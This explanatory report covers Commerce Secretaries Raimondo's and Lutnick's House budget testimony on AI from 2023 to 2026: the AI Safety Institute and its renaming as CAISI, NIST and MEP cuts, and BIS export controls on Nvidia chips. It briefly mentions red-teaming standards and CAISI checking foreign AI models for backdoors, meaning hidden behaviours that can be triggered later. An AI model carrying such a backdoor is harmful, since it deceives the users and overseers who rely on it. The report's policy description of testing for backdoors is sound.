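# What Commerce Secretaries Raimondo and Lutnick told House appropriators about AI

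## What is a Commerce budget hearing, and what can it decide?

A Commerce budget hearing is a public session at which the US Secretary of Commerce explains the President's funding request for the Department of Commerce for the next fiscal year and answers questions from members of Congress. In the House of Representatives, the hearing takes place before the Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (the CJS subcommittee), which drafts the House bill funding the department. Gina Raimondo, who served under President Biden, testified there in 2023 and 2024, and Howard Lutnick, her successor under President Trump, testified in 2025 and 2026.

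Commerce's agencies forecast the weather, count the population, grant patents and promote exports, and members question the secretary about all of it. Two of the smaller agencies matter for artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the federal unit that tests advanced AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which AI chips American companies may sell abroad. Both depend on money from the CJS bill, so the annual hearing is one of the few regular occasions when a secretary has to account for them in public.

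### From the President's request to a law

The US government's fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on 1 October 2026. Work on each year's funding starts with the President's budget request, a proposal without legal force. The request separates discretionary money, which Congress sets each year through appropriations bills, from mandatory money, which other laws provide. The CJS subcommittee deals mainly with discretionary money. In May 2024, according to the transcript in the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2025*, Raimondo asked for $11.4 billion in discretionary money and another $4 billion in mandatory money for regional technology hubs.

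Detailed documents accompany the headline total and explain what each agency would get and why. Members need these to ask precise questions, and under Lutnick they have come late. Grace Meng, a New York Democrat, is the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. In *Ranking Member Meng Remarks at Fiscal Year 2026 Department of Commerce Budget*, Meng (2025) complained that the complete request was still missing on the day of the hearing. A year later, someone on Lutnick's own side also raised the delay: Harold Rogers, the Kentucky Republican who has chaired the subcommittee throughout the period. In *Rogers Remarks at Budget Hearing on Department of Commerce*, Rogers (2026) noted that the committee had received the detailed FY2027 documents only that week.

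At the hearing, the chairman and ranking member make opening statements, the secretary reads a short one, and members then take turns of five minutes each. Eleven members questioned Raimondo in 2024. Most returned for a second round, which Rogers cut to three minutes each because Raimondo had an engagement at noon. Members also use their limited time to raise their districts' concerns, and that morning they asked about Vietnamese plywood and the Baltimore bridge collapse as well as AI.

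A committee votes on the budget at a markup, where it debates and amends a draft bill, not at a hearing. In 2026 the subcommittee held its markup on 30 April, one week after Lutnick testified, so staff must have written much of the draft before the hearing. Meng opposed the bill at the markup because of its cuts (*Ranking Member Meng Remarks*, 2026). The full Appropriations Committee took up the bill on 13 May, when Steny Hoyer (2026), a Maryland Democrat on the committee, reminded colleagues that this was only a first step and predicted that the bill would change very substantially before it reached the President, if it ever did.

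The Senate is one reason to expect changes, because its own CJS subcommittee hears the same secretary and writes its own bill. The two hearings are usually close together. Raimondo testified in the Senate a week after her 2024 House appearance, and Lutnick testified there the day before his House hearing in both 2025 and 2026. The two sets of remarks are easy to confuse, and press reports sometimes combine them.

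The House and Senate must then agree on a single text, pass it and send it to the President, which can take most of a year. Raimondo defended the FY2024 request in April 2023. The Senate Appropriations Committee published its version, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), in July. President Biden signed the final act on 9 March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year it funded. The act provided $83.53 billion for all the agencies in the CJS bill, including Commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

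If Congress has not passed a new appropriations act by October, it normally passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's funding level and usually forbids them to start new activities. A secretary may therefore make a persuasive case for a new programme in the spring and still have no money for it the following winter, even if no one in Congress voted against it.

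### What an answer binds

A secretary's answer at a hearing has no legal force. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress can face prosecution, but a secretary breaks no law by making a promise in good faith and later dropping it, or by being overruled by the White House. In 2025, for example, Meng said Lutnick had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he would maintain the programmes of the Economic Development Administration, which supports distressed communities, and that he did not support dismantling the Minority Business Development Agency. Within months the administration proposed to end funding for both. Members could confront him with his Senate testimony but could do little else with it.

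An appropriations act fixes how much an agency may spend and for what purpose, and it can forbid spending on a particular activity. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 also limits the President's power to withhold money that Congress has provided. An administration can still fail to comply. Meng accused the administration of freezing grants in violation of the 1974 act, and said the department was more than a month late in sending legally required details of its FY2025 operating plan.

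After the hearing and before the act passes, each committee issues a report with its bill. The report explains the figures and directs agencies to do things the bill leaves out, such as studying a problem or briefing the committee by a certain date. These directions are not law unless the act adopts them, but agencies mostly follow them because the same committee will write their budget again next year.

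A hearing has most of its practical effect through the appropriations bill. A secretary's answers can win or lose votes for a line in the bill, and a member who dislikes them can try to write a restriction into the text. In 2024, Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, attacked a new BIS rule restricting firearm exports. Raimondo defended the rule and made no concessions. Clyde could not repeal it at the hearing, but he told her that he could not support the budget increase she wanted for the bureau.

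Because the answers bind so little, their exact wording matters. Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, asked Raimondo in the same hearing for two commitments on broadband grants: to approve a state plan that complied with the law's ban on rate regulation, and to approve Virginia's plan as submitted. She replied, "I cannot commit to the last one. I'll commit to the first one," which is clear enough for someone to check later. Lutnick was vaguer in 2025, when Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked him to commit to fully funding a trial run of the census. The Census Project's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Testifies on Fiscal Year 2026 Funding Request* (2025) reports that he promised to "deliver the structure to have the greatest census", which doesn't commit him to any sum.

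Very often a secretary responds to a question by offering to find out the answer. Raimondo did so in 2024 when Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, asked about NIST's backlog in certifying encryption products. Members can also follow up with written questions, known in Congress as questions for the record. Rogers closed the 2024 hearing by giving members seven days to submit them. The department's written replies can be more exact than a secretary's spoken answers because specialists usually draft them. But they depend on the department's willingness to reply, and in his opening statement in 2026 Rogers told Lutnick that the department must ensure responses to members' written questions.

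### NIST, its AI unit and BIS

NIST is the government's laboratory for measurement science and technical standards. Its researchers develop reliable ways to measure things, from physical quantities to the strength of encryption, and companies and other agencies build on the results. It also runs programmes for industry, including the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), which funds centres that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. NIST is not a regulator and most of its standards are voluntary, but it can cause considerable trouble for a firm that needs one of its certificates, as the encryption backlog suggests.

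The AI unit has the same character. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its staff develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. In 2024, Raimondo described its job as settling questions such as what counts as adequate red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Lutnick's *Remarks as Prepared* for the 2026 hearing described the job as advancing the "metrology" of AI systems (the science of measuring them) and helping industry deploy them.

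Under either name, the unit tests models and gives advice, but it has no power to license a model or keep one off the market. At the 2024 hearing, Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, asked Raimondo about faked images. She said that NIST would work out what adequate watermarking looks like, but that the department would need Congress's help to require companies to label AI-generated content.

BIS, by contrast, is a regulator that writes and enforces export controls, the rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. It can refuse or revoke a licence. It can also place a foreign organisation on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell that organisation controlled US goods. It can fine companies that evade the rules, and its agents build criminal cases with the Justice Department. The firearms rule that angered Clyde would,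 by his account, automatically revoke about 2,000 active licences.

With a larger budget, the AI unit could hire scientists and run more tests, but companies may still ignore its findings. BIS could use more money to hire analysts and agents to enforce rules that already carry penalties. BIS can also tighten or loosen its controls on AI chips between budgets without asking the appropriators first.

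The bureau's powers also make it harder to question in public. When Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, praised the department in 2024 for restricting chip sales by Intel and Qualcomm to the Chinese company Huawei, Raimondo answered that she was technically not allowed to discuss particular licence revocations. She could describe the policy and cite totals, but a public hearing may reveal very little about individual licences, which are often what a member most wants to know about.

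### The four hearings and what survives of them

Between April 2023 and April 2026 Raimondo and Lutnick each faced the House subcommittee twice.

| Hearing | Witness | Chairman | Ranking member | Total Commerce request | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2023 (FY2024) | Raimondo | Rogers | Matt Cartwright | $12.3 billion discretionary, $4 billion mandatory | Printed volume, catalogued as incomplete; chairman's opening remarks; webcast announced |
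| 8 May 2024 (FY2025) | Raimondo | Rogers | Matt Cartwright | $11.4 billion discretionary, $4 billion mandatory | Printed transcript, with attachments missing online |
| 5 June 2025 (FY2026) | Lutnick | Rogers | Grace Meng | Complete request unpublished on the day | Video; written statement; ranking member's opening remarks; outside summary |
| 23 April 2026 (FY2027) | Lutnick | Rogers | Grace Meng | $9.2 billion discretionary | Video; prepared remarks; chairman's opening remarks |

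The 2023 hearing took place as scheduled on 18 April. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2023) for that day lists Raimondo as the witness. A year later, Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the full Appropriations Committee, reminded Raimondo of what they had discussed at "the hearing last year" about American investment in Chinese technology. The request figures come from the advance notice in Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2023). The AI Safety Institute did not yet exist in April 2023, so Raimondo could not have defended its budget, and her silence about it is not significant.

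Only the 2024 hearing has a readily searchable transcript. A printed volume also exists for 2023, the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, science, and related agencies appropriations for 2024* (2024), and the University of Pennsylvania's library catalogue lists the Commerce hearing among its contents. The catalogue entry is marked "Part 1 incomplete", with no explanation of what is missing. The Government Publishing Office published the 2023 volume in 2024 and the 2024 volume in 2025, so a long delay is normal. Searches found no printed transcript for either of Lutnick's House appearances.

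Even the 2024 transcript is incomplete. The online text has only a notice that the graphics are unavailable in place of Raimondo's written statement, and another such notice after the adjournment, where these volumes often print the replies to written questions. Some of the spoken figures are also unreliable. DeLauro appears to ask about an increase of "5,000,012 positions", which must be $5 million and 12 positions. Raimondo speaks of a $223 million increase for BIS, but that is almost certainly the bureau's whole budget, since Cartwright and Clyde both put the increase at about $32 million.

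Video is the fullest record of Lutnick's testimony. The House committee's website has the 2025 hearing, and Govly's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Testifies on Budget* (2026), a listing for government contractors, points to a C-SPAN recording of the 2026 hearing. The written sources are narrower. Prepared remarks leave out the answers to questions, and outside summaries focus on what interests their authors. The Census Project, for example, covered the 2025 hearing closely, but only for what it meant for the census. AI may therefore have come up at a hearing even if a summary or opening statement doesn't mention it.

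## What did each secretary say about the AI institute and NIST's budget?

In 2024 Raimondo asked House appropriators for $30 million for the AI Safety Institute and told them that its standards would help the public trust AI. Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it and shifted its work towards measurement, national security and help for industry. At the same time, he proposed deep cuts to NIST, the agency that houses it.

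### Before the institute: April 2023

Little is known about what Raimondo told the House about NIST in 2023. Hill Heat's notice of the 18 April hearing mentions one NIST item from the request, $97 million for work on climate change and environmental sustainability. NIST was already working on AI by then, but it is unclear whether any member asked her about that work.

Raimondo gave the Senate a written statement dated 26 April 2023, although its House heading makes it easy to mistake for her House testimony. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2024 Funding Request* (2023) lists her as the witness before the Senate's CJS subcommittee that afternoon, eight days after her House appearance.

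### Raimondo's case in May 2024

A year later, AI was the second priority in Raimondo's opening statement, after keeping American technology and capital from China. Besides the $30 million for the institute, she wanted money for an AI policy lab at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications. She said the country needed to "invest and go fast" on AI, but also to "keep a lid on the risks".

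Matt Cartwright, the Pennsylvania Democrat who was then ranking member, asked Raimondo whether she worried about hiring and keeping technical experts. "I worry about it constantly," she replied, according to the U.S. Congress transcript, giving the institute as her example. She said she wanted the money because the government could not know what was happening at the cutting edge of AI without the best scientists. She was pleased with the results so far, and said the department had just recruited a leading scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She did not name the recruit or say how many people $30 million would pay for.

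Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shared Raimondo's concern about staff. In *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, they warned that the United States was falling behind its allies in expertise at testing AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute had started with £100 million (about $126 million) and had hired well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal. Raimondo's $30 million was less than a quarter of that, although the British figure was initial funding and not necessarily one year's budget.

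Cartwright then asked Raimondo what she planned to spend the AI money on. She said the institute would create standards and would have to determine what counts as adequate watermarking and adequate red-teaming.

A watermark is a signal that a company builds into an AI-generated image, recording or text so that people or software can recognise it later. It can be a visible label or a pattern too faint to notice. To be of much use, it has to survive ordinary handling such as cropping and compression. Otherwise, a company could keep a promise to watermark its images by adding a logo that anyone can cut off. It also has to be hard for forgers to add to genuine material.

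Red-teaming has the same problem. One company might spend an afternoon trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model while another spends months doing so with outside specialists, and both could truthfully tell customers that they had red-teamed their models. With an agreed standard, customers and officials could tell the two efforts apart.

Joseph Morelle returned to faked images later in the hearing. He had introduced a bill to ban sharing AI-generated pornography of people without their consent, and he said that 96 percent of deepfakes online were pornographic or intimate. He asked how NIST would help people tell whether what they were looking at was real.

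Raimondo said that NIST would develop the science of distinguishing authentic material from AI-generated material, alongside its work on watermarks. She said Congress would have to act to make labelling compulsory. "It's all about trust," she said. She said AI might help cure cancer and create medicines faster, but people had to trust it first.

Her plan was better suited to misinformation than to the abuse that worried Morelle. A watermark can show viewers that a video is fake, but a fake pornographic video may humiliate its subject even when everyone knows it is fake. Its maker can also use software that adds no watermark. Morelle's bill would deal with the disclosure of such videos, which NIST has no power to prohibit.

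Raimondo acknowledged this limit on the department's powers. She had already told Cartwright that "Congress needs to legislate as it relates to AI" and that she looked forward to supporting the effort, though she proposed no specific bill. Morelle ended by saying that too few people were discussing the data used to train AI models. His time had run out, so he asked to discuss this with her staff.

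No Republican asked about the institute that morning. Their questions about NIST concerned its encryption backlog and a draft framework on patents. Ben Cline criticised the framework because it would let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to override patents on federally funded inventions. Jake Ellzey, discussing a proposed supply-chain office, objected to new bureaucracy, which he said was very hard to shrink once it had grown. Nobody openly opposed the institute at its first House budget hearing, but no member of the Republican majority spoke in support of it.

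### How much was the FY2025 request for AI?

The $30 million that Raimondo requested was about 0.26 percent of the department's $11.4 billion discretionary request. Two weeks later, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, presented the agency's $1.5 billion request to the House Science Committee. In her testimony, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, she asked for $311.5 million for buildings and maintenance alone, more than ten times the sum for the AI institute. Roof leaks at NIST had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars.

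Other accounts of the FY2025 request give larger sums for AI. The largest, $65 million, comes from the President's budget and covers the whole Commerce Department. Kraprayoon and colleagues quote the passage, in which the administration said it would use the money to carry out central parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Locascio's figure of $50.0 million covered only NIST, including both the institute and NIST's other work under the executive order.

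The simplest explanation is that the department wanted $65 million for AI, including $50 million for NIST, of which $30 million was for the institute. The NTIA policy lab would then account for at least part of the remaining $15 million. This is an inference, because neither Raimondo nor Locascio broke the figures down this way.

Raimondo could also have misspoken, as she almost certainly did when she described the export-control bureau's whole budget as an increase. But she evidently had accurate figures for NIST, because in the same hearing she said it wanted $14 million more for quantum research, which agrees with Locascio's $13.9 million.

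A fourth figure, $47.7 million, may be NIST's $50.0 million expressed as an increase over existing spending. Locascio called the quantum money an increase above the FY2024 level but wrote only that the request "includes" $50.0 million for AI, so her AI figure could be a total. Only NIST's detailed budget papers could confirm this. The figure for the institute itself is Raimondo's $30 million. Figures of $50 million or $65 million for the institute probably include other AI work.

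### Lutnick turns the institute into CAISI

On 3 June 2025, two days before his first House budget hearing, Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He explained the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

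Lutnick's complaint is hard to defend as a description of what the institute had done. The institute had no regulatory powers, and he named no company it had limited or speech it had censored. His complaint is stronger as a criticism of what the Biden administration had planned. In the budget passage on the $65 million, the administration referred to money to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI" and said that regulators considering new rules would use the institute's guidance on matters including watermarking and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". Raimondo had also asked the House for a law on labelling. A company could reasonably expect some of the voluntary standards to become compulsory.

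Under the new remit, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Its staff make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for abilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick told them to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also help write security guidelines and voluntary standards, and work on test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

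Much of this continued the institute's work. The institute's job under the Biden budget had also included evaluating dangerous capabilities and conducting red-team tests, and the office stayed inside NIST. A developer that had been sharing models with the government for safety tests could have continued much as before under the new name.

The clearest additions concern foreign countries. CAISI assesses rival countries' AI systems, including whether they contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone can trigger later. It also tracks international competition in AI. It represents the United States abroad against what the department called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and works with another part of NIST to secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Those last two jobs are in tension with testing, because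 an office that promotes American products abroad has a reason to test them leniently at home.

Lutnick's list did not include watermarking, deepfakes or algorithmic discrimination. Most of Raimondo's discussion of the institute with members a year earlier had been about watermarking and deepfakes. CAISI could still cover watermarking in its general standards work, but Lutnick did not ask it to.

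The written accounts of the House hearing on 5 June do not make clear whether any member asked Lutnick about the change. Meng did not mention it in her opening remarks, although she made many complaints about the department. International Trade Today's *Lutnick Says Deals Will Include Zero Tariffs on Some Natural Resources* (2025) covers tariffs, including an exchange in which Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, held up a banana to complain about prices. FYI, a science policy news service, reported that members of both parties were worried about staffing at the National Weather Service.

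The government's catalogue lists a fuller record for that day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2026* (2025). Until someone checks that volume or the video, it would be wrong to say that the House ignored the change.

Lutnick did not mention CAISI in his opening statement at a Senate hearing on 4 June, the day after the announcement. He mentioned AI twice, according to the complete statement in Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, once in connection with experimental weather forecasts and once in connection with fake websites that people use to obtain trademarks.

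### The cuts to NIST and the manufacturing programme

The FY2026 request would have cut NIST by $325 million, a figure that Jerry Moran, the Kansas Republican who chairs the Senate's CJS subcommittee, read out at the same Senate hearing. It also proposed eliminating the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP). Raimondo had requested $175 million for MEP in 2024, nearly six times her request for the AI institute. Ending the programme at that funding level would save a little over half of the cut, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere in the agency.

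Members of both parties objected to ending MEP. In the House, Meng called it a successful, bipartisan programme that helped small manufacturers in every state, and said that ending it contradicted the administration's goal of bringing manufacturing jobs back to America. In the Senate, Moran told Lutnick that he supported saving money, but he singled out MEP as a popular programme, including in Kansas.

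Their case rests partly on NIST's figures. Locascio had testified that MEP centres worked with more than 36,000 manufacturers in a year and helped to create or retain more than 107,000 jobs. Some of those jobs might have existed without the centres, so the figures probably overstate what the programme achieved. Even so, the claimed benefits are large for a programme costing $175 million, and anyone making a serious case for abolishing it would have to dispute them.

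Lutnick defended the decision in the Senate (Friedman, 2025, *Commerce Secretary Lutnick defends plans to cut NIST manufacturing program supporting local AI projects*). In his brief written case to the House in April 2026, he said the budget "slashes unnecessary and wasteful spending at NIST, and also eliminates the Manufacturing ..." He did not identify the waste or explain what was wrong with MEP.

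In the rest of that statement, he credited tariffs and trade deals, and pointed to private projects such as the $265 billion that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was investing. This suggests he expected them to make manufacturing grow without MEP. Some of MEP's smaller clients may win orders from a new chip plant, but those orders would not replace the advice they would lose.

The FY2027 request that Lutnick was defending cut Commerce's total by 16.5 percent from the enacted level. Rogers told the hearing that it "reiterates and builds on" the previous year's budget. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (2026) reports that the House proposed $725 million for NIST's main research account, $4 million below the request and $119 million below FY2026. The administration had therefore requested about $115 million below the FY2026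 level, a cut of roughly 14 percent.

In the same statement, Lutnick gave CAISI one sentence. He wrote that the centre used the department's expertise to "advance the metrology of rapidly developing AI systems" and to support industry in deploying them in the United States and abroad. In June 2025 he had begun with almost the same words about the department's "vast scientific and industrial expertise", but then mentioned finding vulnerabilities and threats. His 2026 summary replaced these with support for deployment, though a single sentence is weak evidence that the centre's work had changed.

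He also gave no budget figure for CAISI, though his statement included dollar amounts for export enforcement, trade enforcement, the United States Investment Accelerator and NOAA's ships. A member who relied on the statement would not have known whether the administration wanted CAISI to grow, shrink or stay the same while NIST's research budget fell.

### Two cases for the same office

Raimondo and Lutnick both wanted American companies to lead in AI and thought NIST's scientists could help, but they disagreed about what might hold the companies back. Raimondo thought it was public distrust, because people would not accept AI unless they could tell real content from fake and knew that someone had tested the systems properly. Locascio told the Science Committee, "If new technologies are not trusted, they are not adopted." On this view, safety standards help companies sell their products.

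Lutnick thought government, both American and foreign, was the greater danger. He wanted CAISI to measure what AI systems could do, look for serious security risks and otherwise help companies get their products into use. Better measurement would also serve Raimondo's purpose, since nobody can set a standard for adequate red-teaming without a reliable way to measure the results. The practical difference is that Raimondo wanted Congress to make at least one standard, the labelling of AI-generated content, compulsory, while Lutnick wanted the standards to stay voluntary.

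Neither secretary's budget request fully matched what they said about AI. Raimondo called AI the defining technology of the generation but requested 0.26 percent of her department's discretionary budget to make it safe. Lutnick said that CAISI would support industry in deploying AI, but he proposed abolishing MEP, which Friedman noted was already helping manufacturers use AI.

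## What did each secretary say about AI chips and export controls?

Raimondo told House appropriators in 2024 that American companies should keep selling ordinary chips to China but withhold the few technologies it could not get elsewhere. Lutnick called for tougher enforcement and asked for far more money for it. But while he was secretary, the administration approved sales to China of powerful Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could not easily replace.

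### Raimondo's choke points

AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run models, and armed forces can use the same chips. Officials call goods with both civilian and military uses "dual-use". Raimondo told Rogers that the hard part of her department's work was finding out which commercial technologies China lacked and wanted for its military.

Raimondo gave her fullest account of where to draw the line in reply to Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland Democrat. He asked how she balanced security against economic need, citing Boeing, which has to sell aircraft to China even though relations might turn hostile. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, she wanted to concentrate on "choke point technologies, things that we have that they can't otherwise get access to". She said the department was not trying to end all trade with China, or even all technology trade, and that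 China made many chips itself and could buy others elsewhere.

The argument depends on how easily China can replace a product. If BIS bans the sale of a widely available chip, the Chinese buyer goes to another supplier, and an American company loses revenue without keeping the chip out of China. If only American companies make the product, the buyer has to go without it. Few technologies come from a single country, which is why Raimondo wanted to work with Japan and the Netherlands on semiconductors. Companies in both countries make machines that advanced chip factories need, so either government could undo an American ban by letting its companies sell those machines to China.

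Jake Ellzey's questions about American chips in the drones Russia was using against Ukraine exposed a weakness in this approach. Raimondo replied that Russia was resorting to chips from breast pumps and refrigerators because the controls had cut off its supply of better ones. The controls may well have slowed Russia down, but the drones still worked, and a choke-point policy deliberately leaves that kind of chip on sale. AI presents a similar problem, because a developer without the best chips can partly compensate by using more of the weaker ones.

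Ellzey also asked what would happen if China seized TSMC. "It would be absolutely devastating," Raimondo said, because the United States bought 92 percent of its leading-edge chips from TSMC in Taiwan.

On Huawei, Raimondo assured Ellzey that BIS was "tightening screws" and revoking licences as it learned more about the threat. She had told Rogers that she had put more Chinese companies on the Entity List than any previous commerce secretary, and that the previous year had brought more convictions for export violations than any before it. BIS had also imposed its largest civil penalty on a single company, the hard-drive maker Seagate.

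These figures measure how much enforcement the department was doing, not how many restricted chips still reached China. A record number of convictions could reflect more smuggling as well as better policing.

In the 2023 exchange that DeLauro later recalled, Raimondo also favored narrow controls on American investment in China, saying that limits should target investments that directly affected national security.

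### A $32 million increase and a dispute about guns

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) confirms that the $223 million "increase" in Raimondo's 2024 opening statement was the bureau's whole budget. The actual increase was $32.4 million and 26 positions, on top of an existing $191 million. A letter urging appropriators to support the request, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), gives the increase as $31.4 million, which matches the increase in the defence-related part of the bureau's budget.

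About $8.9 million of the new money would fund work under President Biden's executive order on AI. Another $8 million would pay for export control officers abroad, including in Finland and Taiwan, and a further $8 million would pay for work with other countries on export control policy. The rest would go to technical expertise and computer systems.

Raimondo argued that BIS's budget had been flat since 2023 while licence applications were rising. The budget papers strengthen her case. Pay rises, rent and other inflation would cost BIS $18.2 million in FY2025, and it planned to offset this with cuts of the same amount. With a flat budget, it would therefore have had to cut nearly a tenth of its spending on existing work.

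Raimondo lost Andrew Clyde's support for the increase over the firearms rule, which shortened export licences from four years to one and required officials to consider applications case by case. Clyde cited an estimate by the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the firearms industry's trade association, that the rule could cost the industry more than $250 million. He asked whether that would harm American competitiveness.

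"National security has to come before commerce," Raimondo answered. She compared gun makers with semiconductor companies, which had also lost revenue when she barred them from selling certain chips to China. She said American guns sent to legitimate buyers abroad were ending up with drug traffickers and terrorists. The rule covered 36 countries and would affect less than 10 percent of gun exports, and companies that lost licences could reapply. Clyde replied that a $250 million loss was not narrow.

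Their dispute was about guns, but it could also affect the control of AI chips because BIS receives its money through a single appropriation. A member who opposes an increase because of guns also opposes the money for officers who look for smuggled chips.

### Lutnick's warning in June 2025

A year later Lutnick also asked for tougher enforcement against China. He told the House subcommittee that China was trying to copy American technology, according to Jain's *Howard Lutnick Calls For Tougher Enforcement Of Export Restrictions On China*, a summary for the investors' site Stocktwits that credits a Bloomberg report. Lutnick said that Chinese AI developers "are behind us, but they are working with the central government" to overtake the United States.

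The warning supports strict controls if limited access to American chips is keeping China behind. It can also support looser controls, on the theory that Chinese developers who depend on American chips will buy less from Chinese chipmakers. Lutnick made the second argument within weeks.

Hill Heat (2025) lists an additional $122 million for BIS in the budget that Lutnick was defending, but the total increase was $112 million. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) gives that total for the bill that House appropriators released in July, which matched the administration's request of $303 million. The $122 million again seems to be the increase in the defence-related part of the budget, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) puts at $121.8 million. Other spending must therefore have been due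 to fall by about $10 million.

Lutnick was cutting most of the department, but he wanted an increase for BIS more than three times the one Raimondo had requested. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told another House panel a week later that the money would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

### Would the new agents pay for themselves?

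Lutnick returned in April 2026 with a still larger request.

| Budget request | Secretary | Total for BIS | Increase over the previous year | Total positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 | Raimondo | $223 million | $32 million | 611 |
| FY2026 | Lutnick | $303 million | $112 million | 830 |
| FY2027 | Lutnick | $450 million | $215 million | 1,077 |

In his prepared remarks, Lutnick said the increase would pay for "hundreds" of special agents to stop the theft of American technology. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* reports that it would pay for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. That is about $486,000 per post, which presumably covers equipment, offices and other costs as well as pay.

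Lutnick told the subcommittee that the agents would bring in more than they cost. BIS would stop companies from breaking the rules, he said, "but then we fine these companies and make way, way more revenue". *More Guards, No Guides*, a note on the request by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, gives a more precise version of his claim, that agents bring in three to ten times their cost each year.

The bureau's recent penalties give some idea of whether that is realistic. They totaled $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), a July statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The 2025 total is a little more than twice the annual cost of the new posts, and the 2024 total is about a tenth of that cost.

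But the existing staff produced those penalties, and the return on the new staff depends on how much they would add. Kessler said the enforcement unit had 299 positions. If the 313 new employees brought in as much per person as a unit of that size did in 2025, they would add about $340 million a year, or a little over twice their cost. At the 2024 rate, they would add only about $17 million. To meet even the lower end of Lutnick's range, they would have to bring in about $456 million a year, more than the whole bureau imposed in 2025.

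A few large cases account for most of the money, which makes any forecast unreliable. Kessler pointed to a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems over chip-design software. He presented the rise since 2024 as proof that enforcement had been "anemic" before Trump. But 2024 was a poor baseline, because the Seagate case alone brought a $300 million penalty in 2023.

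Kessler's best evidence for Lutnick's claim is that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that by mid-July 2026 administrative penalties had already reached double the 2025 amount. New agents could therefore start on a backlog, though not every case in it will produce a large fine. Kessler also described the indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors may send smugglers like these to prison, but collecting a fine from a shell company abroad is much harder than collecting one from Applied Materials. Fines should also fall if the new agents succeed in deterring violations.

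Neither Lutnick nor Kessler said where the fines go. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act normally requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, and BIS cannot spend it unless Congress provides an exception. Lutnick spoke of revenue for "the United States of America", not for the bureau. The subcommittee would still have to find $152 million within its spending limit every year, even when there were few fines.

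The stronger argument for the agents is that they could stop chips from reaching China illegally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made this argument in a letter to Congress the day before the hearing, saying that enforcement protects the much larger sums Americans are investing in AI. But the agents cannot stop sales that their own bureau has licensed.

### The Nvidia chips that Washington allowed

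Lutnick's warning to the House about China in June 2025 matched government policy at the time. Two months earlier, the administration had blocked exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with Biden-era limits. The administration reversed that decision in July. Lutnick told CNBC that the administration wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips from them.

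In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump went much further and cleared sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. BIS eased its policy in January 2026 and began to consider applications individually, subject to security conditions. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and under the arrangement the chips first enter the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200's Hopper generation, remained barred.

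Lutnick relied on that distinction in his Senate testimony on 22 April 2026, the day before he appeared in the House. "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had not yet bought any H200s, because their government wanted them to invest in domestic chips.

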